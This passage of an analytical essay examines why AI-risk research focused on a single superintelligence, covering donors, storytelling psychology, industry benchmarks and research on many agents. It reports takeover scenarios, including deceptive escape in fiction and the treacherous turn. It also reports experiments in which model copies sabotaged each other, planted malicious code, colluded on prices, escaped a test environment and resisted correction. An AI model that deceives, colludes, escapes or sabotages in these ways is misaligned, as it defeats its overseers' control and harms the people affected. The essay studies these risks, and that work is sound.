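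The planned book doesn't seem to have appeared. Hanson's next book, *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), written with Kevin Simler, is about the hidden motives behind human behaviour. His academic work closest to the project may be a 2020 paper with Keller Scholl about which jobs become automated. They found no sign that the causes of automation had changed between 1999 and 2019. Hanson also kept arguing about AI on his blog. None of this was nearly as influential as *Superintelligence*, and no research group grew out of the grant.

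Hanson's original 2016 grant was about half the size of MIRI's that year, though it had to last three years instead of one. The gap grew later. MIRI puts its total support from Open Philanthropy at $15.9 million, about 57 times what Hanson received. MIRI had researchers to pay and plans to hire more, while Hanson had asked for part of one professor's salary and an assistant. Donors can renew and enlarge a grant to an existing institute much more easily than they can build an institute around one professor's project.

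### Which came first

Yudkowsky was writing about runaway self-improvement by 1996, four years before the Atkinses helped him start an institute and ten years before Thiel's first matching fund, so the donors can't have given him the idea. But they kept his institute going when few other people worked full-time on AI risk. Without them, the field might have had a different central institution or none.

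Open Philanthropy said that conversations over several years with MIRI, which it later funded, had contributed to its decision to investigate AI risk and eventually to make it a focus area. Dewey had written about strategies against a fast takeoff before he helped judge MIRI's work. Christiano, the adviser most optimistic about that work, had collaborated with MIRI. The founders' ideas therefore had some influence on Open Philanthropy before its money influenced the field. None of this is improper in a field with so few experts.

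Funders can still influence research once a field is large. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the popularity of one kind of interpretability research partly to grantmakers' opinions. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has paid out more than $205 million for work on transformative AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the article's criticism of the field's narrow donor base more credible. The preferences of a donor that size could affect what hundreds of people study. There is no comparable testimony that donors told researchers to limit their work to a single AI.

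The Cooperative AI Foundation has a backer with the opposite preference. Macroscopic Ventures, as the backer is now called, wants to reduce the danger of conflict involving AI. In 2021 it promised the foundation $15 million, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy has given MIRI in total. The foundation's first major grant, described in its *Announcements*, was $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that develops game theory for advanced AI agents. The same backer added $3 million.

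The paper counts nevertheless show very little multi-agent safety research up to the end of 2025. The promised $15 million may not all have been spent, and new laboratories take years to train students. But a lack of donors can't fully explain why the subject stayed so small after 2021. To grow, it also needed more people who wanted to do the work, or who knew enough game theory to do it.

In June 2026 the foundation announced a further fund of up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British government research agency. Researchers could apply for up to $1 million each to study large populations of AI agents with different owners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* argues that making individual models safe is no longer enough, because agents with different owners are beginning to interact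 online. Hanson had argued for studying many competing minds since 1994, but large funders jointly funded this work only once companies had started using such agents.

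## Why one agent makes a more vivid story

Founders and donors can keep a picture of the future in circulation for years, but people still have to find it worth repeating. A lone superintelligence makes a good story because it has a goal, makes a plan, hides the plan until it is strong enough, and then strikes. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the last step the treacherous turn, in which an AI that behaved well while it was weak misbehaves once nobody can stop it. Readers will probably remember that step even if they forget everything about returns to self-improvement.

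A failure with many agents is harder to retell. For example, banks, ministries and shipping firms might each hand a few more decisions to AI systems because their competitors have done so. Nobody intends harm, and there is no particular day when people lose control. The storyteller has to explain why each one acted, and most listeners will lose track after a few. If ease of retelling affects which picture people adopt, the single-agent picture could spread even among people who have heard equally good arguments for both.

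### Detail, agency and the single case

Two events together can't be more probable than either of them alone, so adding an event to a forecast can't make the forecast more probable. But it often makes the forecast sound more likely. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination. Of the students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

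Tversky and Kahneman found this conjunction effect among professional forecasters too. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* such a break at 0.47%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, and the estimate for the longer story was more than three times as high.

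The same mistake can make takeover stories seem more likely than they are. If a story has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has only a 26% chance. A reader who finds every step believable may not notice how much lower the total is. But the conjunction effect would also make a detailed story about a thousand competing firms seem more likely, so it favours the lone machine only if the steps in that story are easier to connect. They probably are, because the machine's goal explains all of them.

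People also readily see intentions. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described living beings, often a bully chasing a couple. This is good evidence that people prefer stories with characters, but the film had three, and viewers followed them without trouble.

Describing AI as if it had a mind seems to affect readers much less than one might expect. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 718 Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", and others that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Overall, the human-like wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions, including their fear of losing control to AI.

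Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, had less confidence in safety testing, and described a chatbot in more human terms than before. Reading about danger may therefore lead people to see more agency in AI. Adding agency to the wording did little to make people see danger, but a few human-like verbs suggest much less agency than a character with a plan.

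The best-known research on single cases is about victims. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. People who saw both gave $1.43, so the statistics seem to have weakened the effect of the girl's story. But a 2016 review of many such experiments found only a small average effect. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

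Small and Loewenstein also found in 2005 that people punish an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an unidentified one, even when they learn nothing useful about the person. This is closer to the case of AI, because a lone superintelligence is a culprit rather than a victim. But the finding is about anger at someone who has already done wrong, while a forecaster has to make people believe in a wrongdoer who doesn't exist yet.

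### Hanson on the distant future

In November 2008, during his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson suggested a different psychological cause. He had read an article in *Science* by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope, who found that people think more abstractly about things that are far from them in time, space or social terms. For example, students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when they expected the experiment to take place later. People also describe outsiders more abstractly than members of their own group, and see outsiders' traits as more stable.

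The distant future is far away in several of these senses. Hanson concluded that people are primed to expect an inevitable global conflict with "an alien united them", and to overlook a future in which trillions of quirky creatures mostly get along and enjoy simple daily pleasures. He added that a bias towards a view doesn't make the view wrong.

Yudkowsky thought Hanson had overcorrected. Even if people are biased towards a picture with nine features, the real future needn't lack all nine. He argued that the evidence would support only the weaker claim that people neglect futures lacking at least one of them. Hanson replied that people seem to keep adding features that fit, however many a scenario already has, but he conceded that the article reported no direct test of this.

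Hanson's argument is almost the reverse of the argument from vividness. He argues that a united enemy appeals to people because they think about the future too abstractly, whereas on the argument from vividness, a lone machine appeals to them because it is concrete. Both could be true if people start with a vague outline of an enemy and then enjoy filling it in. Hanson's argument would also help explain why Moravec's and Kurzweil's futures start with many separate actors but blur into one expanding intelligence as they get further away. But an "alien united them" could also be a million machines with a common purpose, so his argument better explains why people expect unity than why they expect a single machine.

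People can think concretely about an unfamiliar risk if they get help. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, had Americans spend about six minutes writing about their own lives after some policy failure, while an AI system suggested how to continue. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the writer had to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the writer's daily life. (Neither experiment was about AI risk.)

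Writing about a risk made it feel closer than reading a ready-made story on the same subject did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Writing about a cut in training grants, a slow institutional failure with no villain, had almost exactly the same effect as writing about an attack. So such failures can feel vivid, at least when readers put themselves in the story.

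Opinions about policy moved much more for the cyberattack (0.54 standard deviations) than for satellites (0.16). Perhaps people respond more strongly when there is an attacker. But Ashkinaze and colleagues measured opinions differently in the two experiments, and they had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less.

### Paperclips, Sable and Agent-4

Bostrom introduced his paperclip maximiser in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where it takes up barely a sentence. A superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The example involves one agent and no betrayal. Bostrom used it to show that a highly intelligent machine needn't have sensible goals.

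That point would still hold if there were a second machine. If a rival wanted to make staples, the two could fight over the world's iron or agree to share it, and people would lose their planet either way. Bostrom didn't need the rival, and leaving it out made the example short and easy to retell. But a reader who remembers only the example may take the single machine to be part of the argument.

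Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put a longer story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable, which hides its intentions, escapes onto outside computers and releases a disease that leaves people dependent on its help. Other AI companies matter mainly because one of them might build a competitor to Sable, the only AI whose choices affect the ending.

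The book's general argument also needs only one dangerous AI, because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that any builder's success would be fatal. They tell readers not to take the story as a forecast. They compare it to chess, where one can predict that a far stronger player will win without predicting the moves, and they treat Sable's moves as just one possible game. This is a fair answer to the conjunction problem, because the probability of the conclusion doesn't depend on the probability of this particular plot, but the plot can still make the conclusion feel more likely.

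*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has a larger cast. An American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of AIs and discovers that one of them, Agent-4, is working against it. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only months behind. Without a rival, the Americans could stop and investigate, and the story would lose its suspense. In one ending they carry on, and the American and Chinese AIs agree to build a joint successor, which kills nearly everyone. In the other they slow down and build an AI they can trust, which makes a deal with the Chinese one.

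In *AI 2027*, hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 run at once, but they share a purpose and the story treats them as one character, so the cast is very small. The AI researcher Beren counts the scenario as a recent example of "AI monotheism", the assumption that one AI will end up controlling everything, and contrasts it with *The Age of Em*. That label is a little unfair to the first two-thirds of the plot, which depend on rivalry, but it fits where the plot ends up.

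### What persuades the public

No published experiment seems to have compared a story about one AI with an otherwise similar story about many. The nearest studies test broader questions, such as whether warnings about extinction work at all. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) used news headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a talk Soares gave about his book. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (AI Impacts) and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared different messages.

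| Study | Sample | What people saw | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons in three experiments | Headlines about existential risk, other headlines or none | People rated AI's capacity to cause catastrophe 0.25 to 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale |
| AI Impacts | 500 Americans in the main poll | One of eleven arguments | Estimated chance of catastrophe rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average |
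| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | 18 messages on six themes | Jobs did best and existential risk worst |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event | A talk, a discussion and questions | Average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% |

The effects are mostly small, and the largest rise was measured without a control group, in an audience that had chosen to attend. The 15 audience members who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. A striking story should affect newcomers most, but so should any decent argument that is new to them.

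The poll by AI Impacts comes closest to comparing one agent with many, but the wording of its arguments makes it weak support for the explanation. An argument about competition among many parties was among the least effective at raising people's estimates. However, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* states that argument in extremely general terms, and its argument about AI agents with bad goals refers to "systems" in the plural.

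Arguments about dangerous new agents also did worse than arguments about familiar human problems, such as people using AI to impose their own values or to develop dangerous tools. But the rankings are weak evidence. Only about 45 of the 500 people read each of the eleven arguments, and a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, came third for how compelling people found it.

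Trippenbach and colleagues found that telling a story doesn't by itself make a message effective. One of their weakest messages was a very short story in which AI was a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Plainer messages about jobs and children did better. They also suspected that films such as *The Terminator* make a takeover sound like a matter for superheroes, and that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic because people underestimate exponential growth, but they had not tested either idea on AI stories.

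A real incident may work better than fiction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from the heads of AI companies failed to convince conservatives in focus groups held in July and August. For the second round, the researchers replaced these warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped from its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Many participants were horrified, and catastrophic risk no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

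The incident is a small-scale version of the lone superintelligence story, with one machine, an escape and a deception. It was also real, which could easily explain the whole difference, and Engagious gave no effect sizes. The films participants then mentioned included *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which has a single murderous computer, but also *Maximum Overdrive*, in which machines of every kind turn on people.

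A proper test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could write two stories with the same length, deaths and amount of detail, one with a single AI and the other with a dozen. About 800 readers would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in how likely they found the catastrophe. Asking them to retell the story a week later would show whether the version with a dozen AIs is harder to remember.

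### Robot armies and a book without a plot

Popular fiction is full of machines in large numbers. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with a mass uprising of artificial workers. Audiences clearly don't need a lone machine to enjoy a disaster. But many fictional armies have one purpose, and some have one commander. The killer robots in *The Terminator* serve a single system called Skynet. In the 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, an American defence computer discovers its Soviet counterpart, and the two join forces to rule humanity. The two AIs in one ending of *AI 2027*, published in 2025, do much the same.

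Fiction seems to favour a small number of parties with clear aims. Ten thousand robots marching together are much more common on screen than twelve AIs with different owners, shifting alliances and no common enemy. This preference fits the spread of the "one mind" claim better than that of the "one winner" claim, since the humans win in many of these stories.

*The Age of Em* shows that concrete detail isn't enough either. Hanson describes the daily lives of ems in far more detail than Bostrom gives about paperclips, but the book never spread as far as *Superintelligence*. Hanson's book describes a society without telling a story, and it has no character who wants something and might not get it. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of *Superintelligence* is dense and abstract too.

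Alexander's popular essay *Meditations on Moloch* tells a vivid story about competition that nobody controls, a subject that should be nearly impossible to dramatise. It does this by giving the process a god's name and face. Even a danger that comes from many agents seems to spread more easily as an idea when a writer presents it as a single agent.

Reach also depends on money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that all the videos on the channel run by ControlAI, a British campaign group, had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. A video that the group paid an established YouTube creator to make got 1.6 million views, about 200 times as many. Differences that large could easily outweigh any advantage one plot has over another.

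Vividness is a much weaker explanation of what researchers chose. Bostrom's paperclip example appeared at least seven years after Yudkowsky began writing about runaway self-improvement, so it illustrated a view that some people already held, though it may have helped to recruit others. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars, one of whom thought that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories, which make superintelligence easy to discuss without showing that it is the greatest risk.

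The story's appeal was probably not the main reason specialists held to the lone superintelligence. It was as good a story in 2020 as in 2014, yet most of the specialists surveyed in 2020 had become more doubtful of the scenario. Specialists had meanwhile taken up Christiano's and Critch's accounts of many AIs, neither of which has a villain. The best-known public stories of 2025 still centered on one or two AIs.

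## An industry that builds and ranks single models

By 2020, specialists were taking scenarios with many AIs seriously, but most technical researchers kept studying one model at a time. One reason could be that AI companies make, test and sell single models. The single-agent framing is older than these products, so they can't have caused it, but they may be why it lasted after 2020.

### From scaling laws to "the" AGI

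Singer and Garzino Demo, two philosophers at the University of Pennsylvania, trace a series of incentives that starts with scaling laws. These are formulas that predict how well a model will perform from its size, the amount of data it learns from and the computing power its developers use. Researchers at DeepMind published one of the best known in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training text. Making the model ten times larger cuts the second term by slightly more than half. A company can estimate how much better a larger model will predict text before paying for it. The formula has no term for the number of models, so an executive choosing between enlarging one model and organising twenty had a good forecast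 only for the first.

Benchmarks add to this pressure because they usually score one model at a time. MMLU, a well-known example, has questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Public websites rank models by such scores, and the company at the top gets press coverage, investment, customers and job applications from talented researchers, which all help it pay for the next model. A company that put the same effort into a team of different models would have had no comparable ranking to win.

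Singer and Garzino Demo then point to the companies' plans, such as OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and to forecasts of when the first AGI will arrive. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI that can do any task people routinely do.) They think this language implies that history is leading up to one decisive machine. This is the weakest part of their case, because people can talk about the first aeroplane without thinking there will be only one, and OpenAI's plan described the first AGI as a point on a continuum.

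The rest of the diagnosis is more convincing, but it mostly explains why researchers study one system at a time and gives no reason to expect one winner. If anything, a ranking shows that the leading developers are close together. Singer and Garzino Demo offer no direct evidence, such as interviews or budgets, that a company dropped a project with many models because the rankings wouldn't reward it.

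### Safety tests for one model

Alignment training also usually works on one model at a time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind of answer people prefer. This teaches the model how to respond to a person and doesn't require a second AI.

Companies report their safety tests in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is typical. Its summary assesses "the model", in the singular. It says that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a new one. It also says that the model remains well below Anthropic's own researchers in ability, and it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from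 the model's misalignment as low.

More detailed measurements also assess one model at a time. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic examined transcripts of test conversations for signs that a model had noticed the test and let this affect a choice. It found strong signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. These figures help compare a model with its predecessor, but they don't measure how a thousand copies would behave together.

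In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson could find only two exceptions in system cards: a set of basic tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, in which AIs run competing vending-machine businesses. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which wants more research of this kind, but anyone can check the claim against the published cards.

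Companies have a practical reason to test models one at a time. A developer can examine its own model before release, but it can't test the model alongside agents its competitors haven't built yet. Testing models individually also fits what Trivedi and colleagues call singleton framing, in which researchers treat other agents as part of the environment.

### General intelligence in pieces

Some of the arguments against this approach come from inside the industry. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone. In the paper's example, a group of agents does a financial analysis that no member could do alone. One agent uses a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, and then writes the summary.

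They expect this mainly for economic reasons. The best model isn't worth its price for most jobs, so firms will prefer cheap specialised agents and software that sends each task to a suitable one. Shared communication standards would let agents from different makers find and use each other's skills.

Nobody would have to decide to build an AGI of this kind, and people might not notice when it arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents complete routinely but no member could complete alone. They think this AGI could emerge gradually, or suddenly if somebody connected existing agents through a much better coordinating program. In the sudden case, a fast takeoff could happen without a lone machine that rewrites its own code.

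Tomašev and colleagues propose safety measures that resemble financial regulation more than the design of a mind. Agents would trade in a controlled market, and each would have a verified legal owner. They would put down deposits and lose them for misbehaving, and trading would halt automatically if activity surged. Other rules would stop any group of agents from gathering too much power, much as Moravec's anti-trust clauses were meant to restrain robot corporations. Tomašev and colleagues think transactions between agents may be easier to regulate than the hidden reasoning of one AGI. But they acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of the institutions that run the market.

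In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the picture of one self-improving mind almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from billions of people interacting with an even larger number of AI agents.

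This history doesn't rule out a single winner. Tribes, companies and empires are all societies, and some have conquered their neighbours. An AI society could have millions of members and still take control from everyone else.

Evans and colleagues also argue that a single model contains something like a society. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their steps before answering, produce what look like debates between several points of view. The models became more accurate when researchers encouraged these debates, and training that rewarded only correct answers made the debates more common. But Singer and Garzino Demo would not accept this as a real group, because all the points of view come from the same training data and share its gaps. And if one model can debate itself usefully, it has less need of other minds, which supports Yudkowsky's old argument that one large mind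 could beat a crowd.

Evans and colleagues want institutions to keep AI safe. They compare training from human feedback to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that this can work for billions of agents. Courts work because everyone knows what a judge or a lawyer is supposed to do, whoever holds the job, and Evans and colleagues would like similar roles for AIs. For instance, a government department's AI might audit a company's hiring software, while a court's AI checked the department's AI.

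Some critics of the lone superintelligence picture cite Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* for the idea of a single titanic mind, although Kurzweil expected billions of people to merge with machines. By 2026, the picture seems to have been so familiar that even its critics could read it into a book that described something else.

### Ten thousand copies

Companies now run agents in large groups. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes earlier work with AI as "single-player", with one person using one agent. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic added a feature to its coding tool that lets a lead agent hand out work to several others at once.

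Much larger groups followed. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, all using an unreleased model. OpenAI had told some groups to try to prove that the equations never break down and others to try to prove that they can. Its researchers used another AI tool to collect the best ideas and pass them between groups. The answer took 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, or about three messages per agent per hour if the successful group sent them all.

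Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a team at Anthropic made up of one lead agent and 999 helpers. The team wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours, using a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes. An earlier proof had taken dozens of agents and a human director 11 days. The comparison slightly favors the new team, because it started with 47 results from the earlier proof.

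Companies that charge by the token have a reason to encourage this. OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2's output at $40 per million tokens, so that many tokens would cost about $5.2 million. OpenAI itself estimated the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

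Both teams consisted of copies of one powerful general model, so they looked little like the patchwork of cheap specialists that Tomašev and colleagues expected. A company can therefore keep building and ranking single models while its customers use thousands of copies.

### One agent or a thousand?

It isn't obvious whether a thousand copies of one model, all working towards one goal, are evidence for many agents or for one very large agent. Four possible tests give different answers. (A model's weights are the values it learned in training, and copies of a model have the same ones.)

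| What would make the copies one agent | 1,000 copies on one company's project | 1,000 copies, each working for a different rival firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared weights | One agent | One agent |
| Shared goal | One agent | 1,000 agents |
| Communication | One agent if they can all exchange messages | One for each group that can |
| Same owner | One agent | 1,000 agents |

AI models that share the same weights are not necessarily loyal to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model had to translate the same program, each into a different programming language. None of them knew about the others at first. The copies soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and they locked each other's accounts, shut down each other's work and planted disguised malicious code. Copies of Mythos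 5, the newest model tested, did much better, reaching a truce in 98% of 120 runs. This variation fits Hanson's expectation that copied minds would differ in their loyalty.

Shared weights matter more when the danger is a shared mistake. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 copies independently gave their version of a project the same name. Copies that played rival sellers, each told to maximise its own profit, agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could talk privately. They still matched prices to the penny when they couldn't communicate directly. So separate goals don't guarantee competition, and agents can act together without exchanging messages.

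A standard statistical formula gives a rough estimate of how many independent judges a group of copies is equivalent to. If the errors of any two of n copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging their judgements is as reliable as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. A thousand copies are then equivalent to about 91 independent judges if the correlation is 0.01, ten if it is 0.1 and two if it is 0.5. Adding more copies can't raise the number above 1/ρ. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of ρ for AIs in dangerous situations, and it probably depends heavily on the task. But a large number of copies checking one another could easily provide no more protection than a few independent judges.

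This is a good reason to want different models in a group. Singer and Garzino Demo recommend varying the training data and the basic design, since models that differ only in their instructions share many weaknesses. Anderson wants the AI that monitors an agent to be a different model, preferably from a different family.

A shared goal doesn't turn copies into a single mind either. Anthropic divided the facts relevant to a decision, such as whom to hire, among four copies of a model and let them discuss the decision before voting. A single copy given all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of four Mythos 5 copies did so about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%. The copies in a group often failed to mention or press the one fact that mattered.

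Ownership is the easiest criterion for a court to use. *Autoreflection* (2026) dates Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents, to January 2026. Ownership separates the agents there even if many of them run on the same model. But owners can lose control of their agents. Anderson describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated during a test and attacked another company. He suggests that one could treat the whole swarm as a single agent that is less well aligned than its members.

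The same group can reasonably count as many agents for one purpose and one for another. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) argues more generally that a varied population of individuals can become the material for a new individual at a higher level, as neurons do in a person. For AI risk, the most useful count is probably the number of parties that would resist if one of them tried to take over. By that standard, OpenAI's 10,000 agents were one party, because they had the same owner and overall purpose and probably shared most of their flaws.

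Large teams of copies therefore count against the "one mind" claim more than the "one winner" claim. They may make a single winner more likely, since a company with more computers can run more copies. A thousand rival firms that rent the same model are harder to classify. The copies would act as a thousand separate parties in ordinary business, but perhaps as one if a flaw in the weights led them all to turn on their owners at once.

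### Did research follow deployment?

If what companies build affects what researchers study, research on many agents should have grown as companies began to deploy them. Delaney's review found no multi-agent safety papers from the leading companies up to mid-2024. By the end of August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed rules for markets of agents, Anthropic had published the experiments with copies, and OpenAI had presented an analysis of its swarm at a security conference. As this explanation predicts, Anthropic said one reason to study contact between agents was that it expected more of it in the real world.

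Work has also appeared outside the companies. In a report, the Gradient Institute explains how organisations can analyse the risks of using several agents together. For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had their own email accounts and files, and some of the researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Anderson cites 2026 research on how bad ideas spread between agents, and a result showing that a group can resist correction even if each member would accept it.

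These examples show that research on many agents has grown, but not that its share of the field has. AI safety research as a whole has also been expanding, and anyone who looks for papers on many agents will find some. The paper counts that could settle the question stop at the end of 2025, when the share was still very small.

Some of the research on groups of AIs came before the large deployments. Drexler described a world of many AI services in 2019, and Lewis Hammond and colleagues published a long report on multi-agent risks in early 2025, well before anyone announced a team of 10,000 agents. Some researchers expected the deployments, and others had worried about groups of AIs for different reasons. The deployments seem to have most clearly affected the companies themselves, which began studying the problem once their own products made it hard to avoid.

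Even at Anthropic, release procedures have changed more slowly than research. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 came out less than three weeks after the company's experiments with model copies that fought or colluded with each other, but its main risk judgements were still about one model. Companies release models one at a time, and each release requires a judgement about that model.

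## Researchers in the same community who modelled many agents

Several people who worked alongside Bostrom or Yudkowsky, took money from the same donors or used the same mathematics still wrote about many AIs. They are useful comparison cases because each was exposed to some of the proposed causes of the single-agent framing but not others. If a researcher was heavily exposed to one cause and rejected the framing anyway, that cause can't have been enough by itself.

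### Superintelligence without a superintelligent agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts that AI might improve very fast but doubts that any one machine would do the improving. He assumes that AI will gradually automate every task people do. These include the tasks that make up AI research, such as designing chips, writing benchmarks and searching for better network designs, so each advance in AI will speed up the next. This loop runs through an industry of separate tools, none of which has to rewrite itself or understand the others. Drexler thinks that putting the whole research process into one agent would be harder and gain nothing.

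He calls the result comprehensive AI services. His favourite example is a translation program, which might draw on more knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology than any person has, because that knowledge helps it translate well. But its task is only to translate the text it is given, so it has no use for power or self-protection. If customers want something new, other services develop it.

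Drexler thought people had read too much into the mathematics that makes a single agent look natural. Even a program that never acts, or acts only once, meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions for consistent choice. A group of consistent agents also needn't share a utility function. One service can propose a design while another looks for faults in it, and a customer can consult either, which is impossible with a single mind. Drexler was confident that designers could stop such services from colluding. That looks a little optimistic after Anthropic's experiment in which copies of a model, playing rival sellers, matched prices without talking.

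All this is an argument against "one mind" and only partly against "one winner". Drexler notes that if progress accelerates steeply and the best tools are private, one organisation could get far ahead of everyone else. He also wanted the world to build very strong AI security services before anyone built a dangerous agent, so that a rogue superintelligence would arrive too late to take over. Services powerful enough to stop a takeover might count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though they wouldn't be a single machine.

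*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) is an early response by someone who had discussed the model with Drexler several times and thought the ideas important, but doubted many of the conclusions. Drexler's predictions have had a mixed record since then. Customers pay a great deal for general models that act as agents, though he had expected general agents to add little value. He had in mind agents that transform themselves, however, which today's products don't do. He did better in separating learning from use, since a company trains a model at great expense and then runs many identical copies whose weights stay fixed while they work.

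Drexler trained as an engineer, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky chaired his doctoral committee. He wrote the report at Bostrom's institute, with grants from the European Research Council and the Alexander Tamas Programme on AI Safety. He thanks Bostrom for asking hard questions and giving him a place to study them, and Yudkowsky, Christiano, Critch, Dewey and Tallinn for comments. Few people were closer to the founders, so it was clearly possible to know them well without adopting the framing. But Drexler had been writing about the future for over thirty years, and he traces part of his argument to a conversation with Minsky around 1990, so he may have made up his mind before he came to the institute.

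### A whimper and a bang

Christiano begins *What failure looks like* with the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thinks failure will probably look different and describes it in two parts.

The first part is about measurement. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it, and a system that learns by trial and error from the figures will use whichever works. People can correct this for a while by choosing better measures. Christiano expects that task to become too complicated for them, so that they hand it to other AI systems, which also pursue something easy to measure. In his scenario, investors still own profitable companies on paper but have no real influence, and advisers manipulate them into thinking they do. People do get richer for a time,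 and there may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The second part is about AIs that seek influence. Training tries out an enormous number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. An AI that wants influence has a reason to score well, because that is how it gets deployed. If developers favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain power. Such AIs behave usefully until some shock, perhaps a war or a cyberattack, causes a few automated systems to fail. The failures spread, and at some point people can no longer recover from them. All the influence-seeking AIs then lose their reason to behave well at about the same time. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn carried out by many AIs, which don't need to have planned it together.

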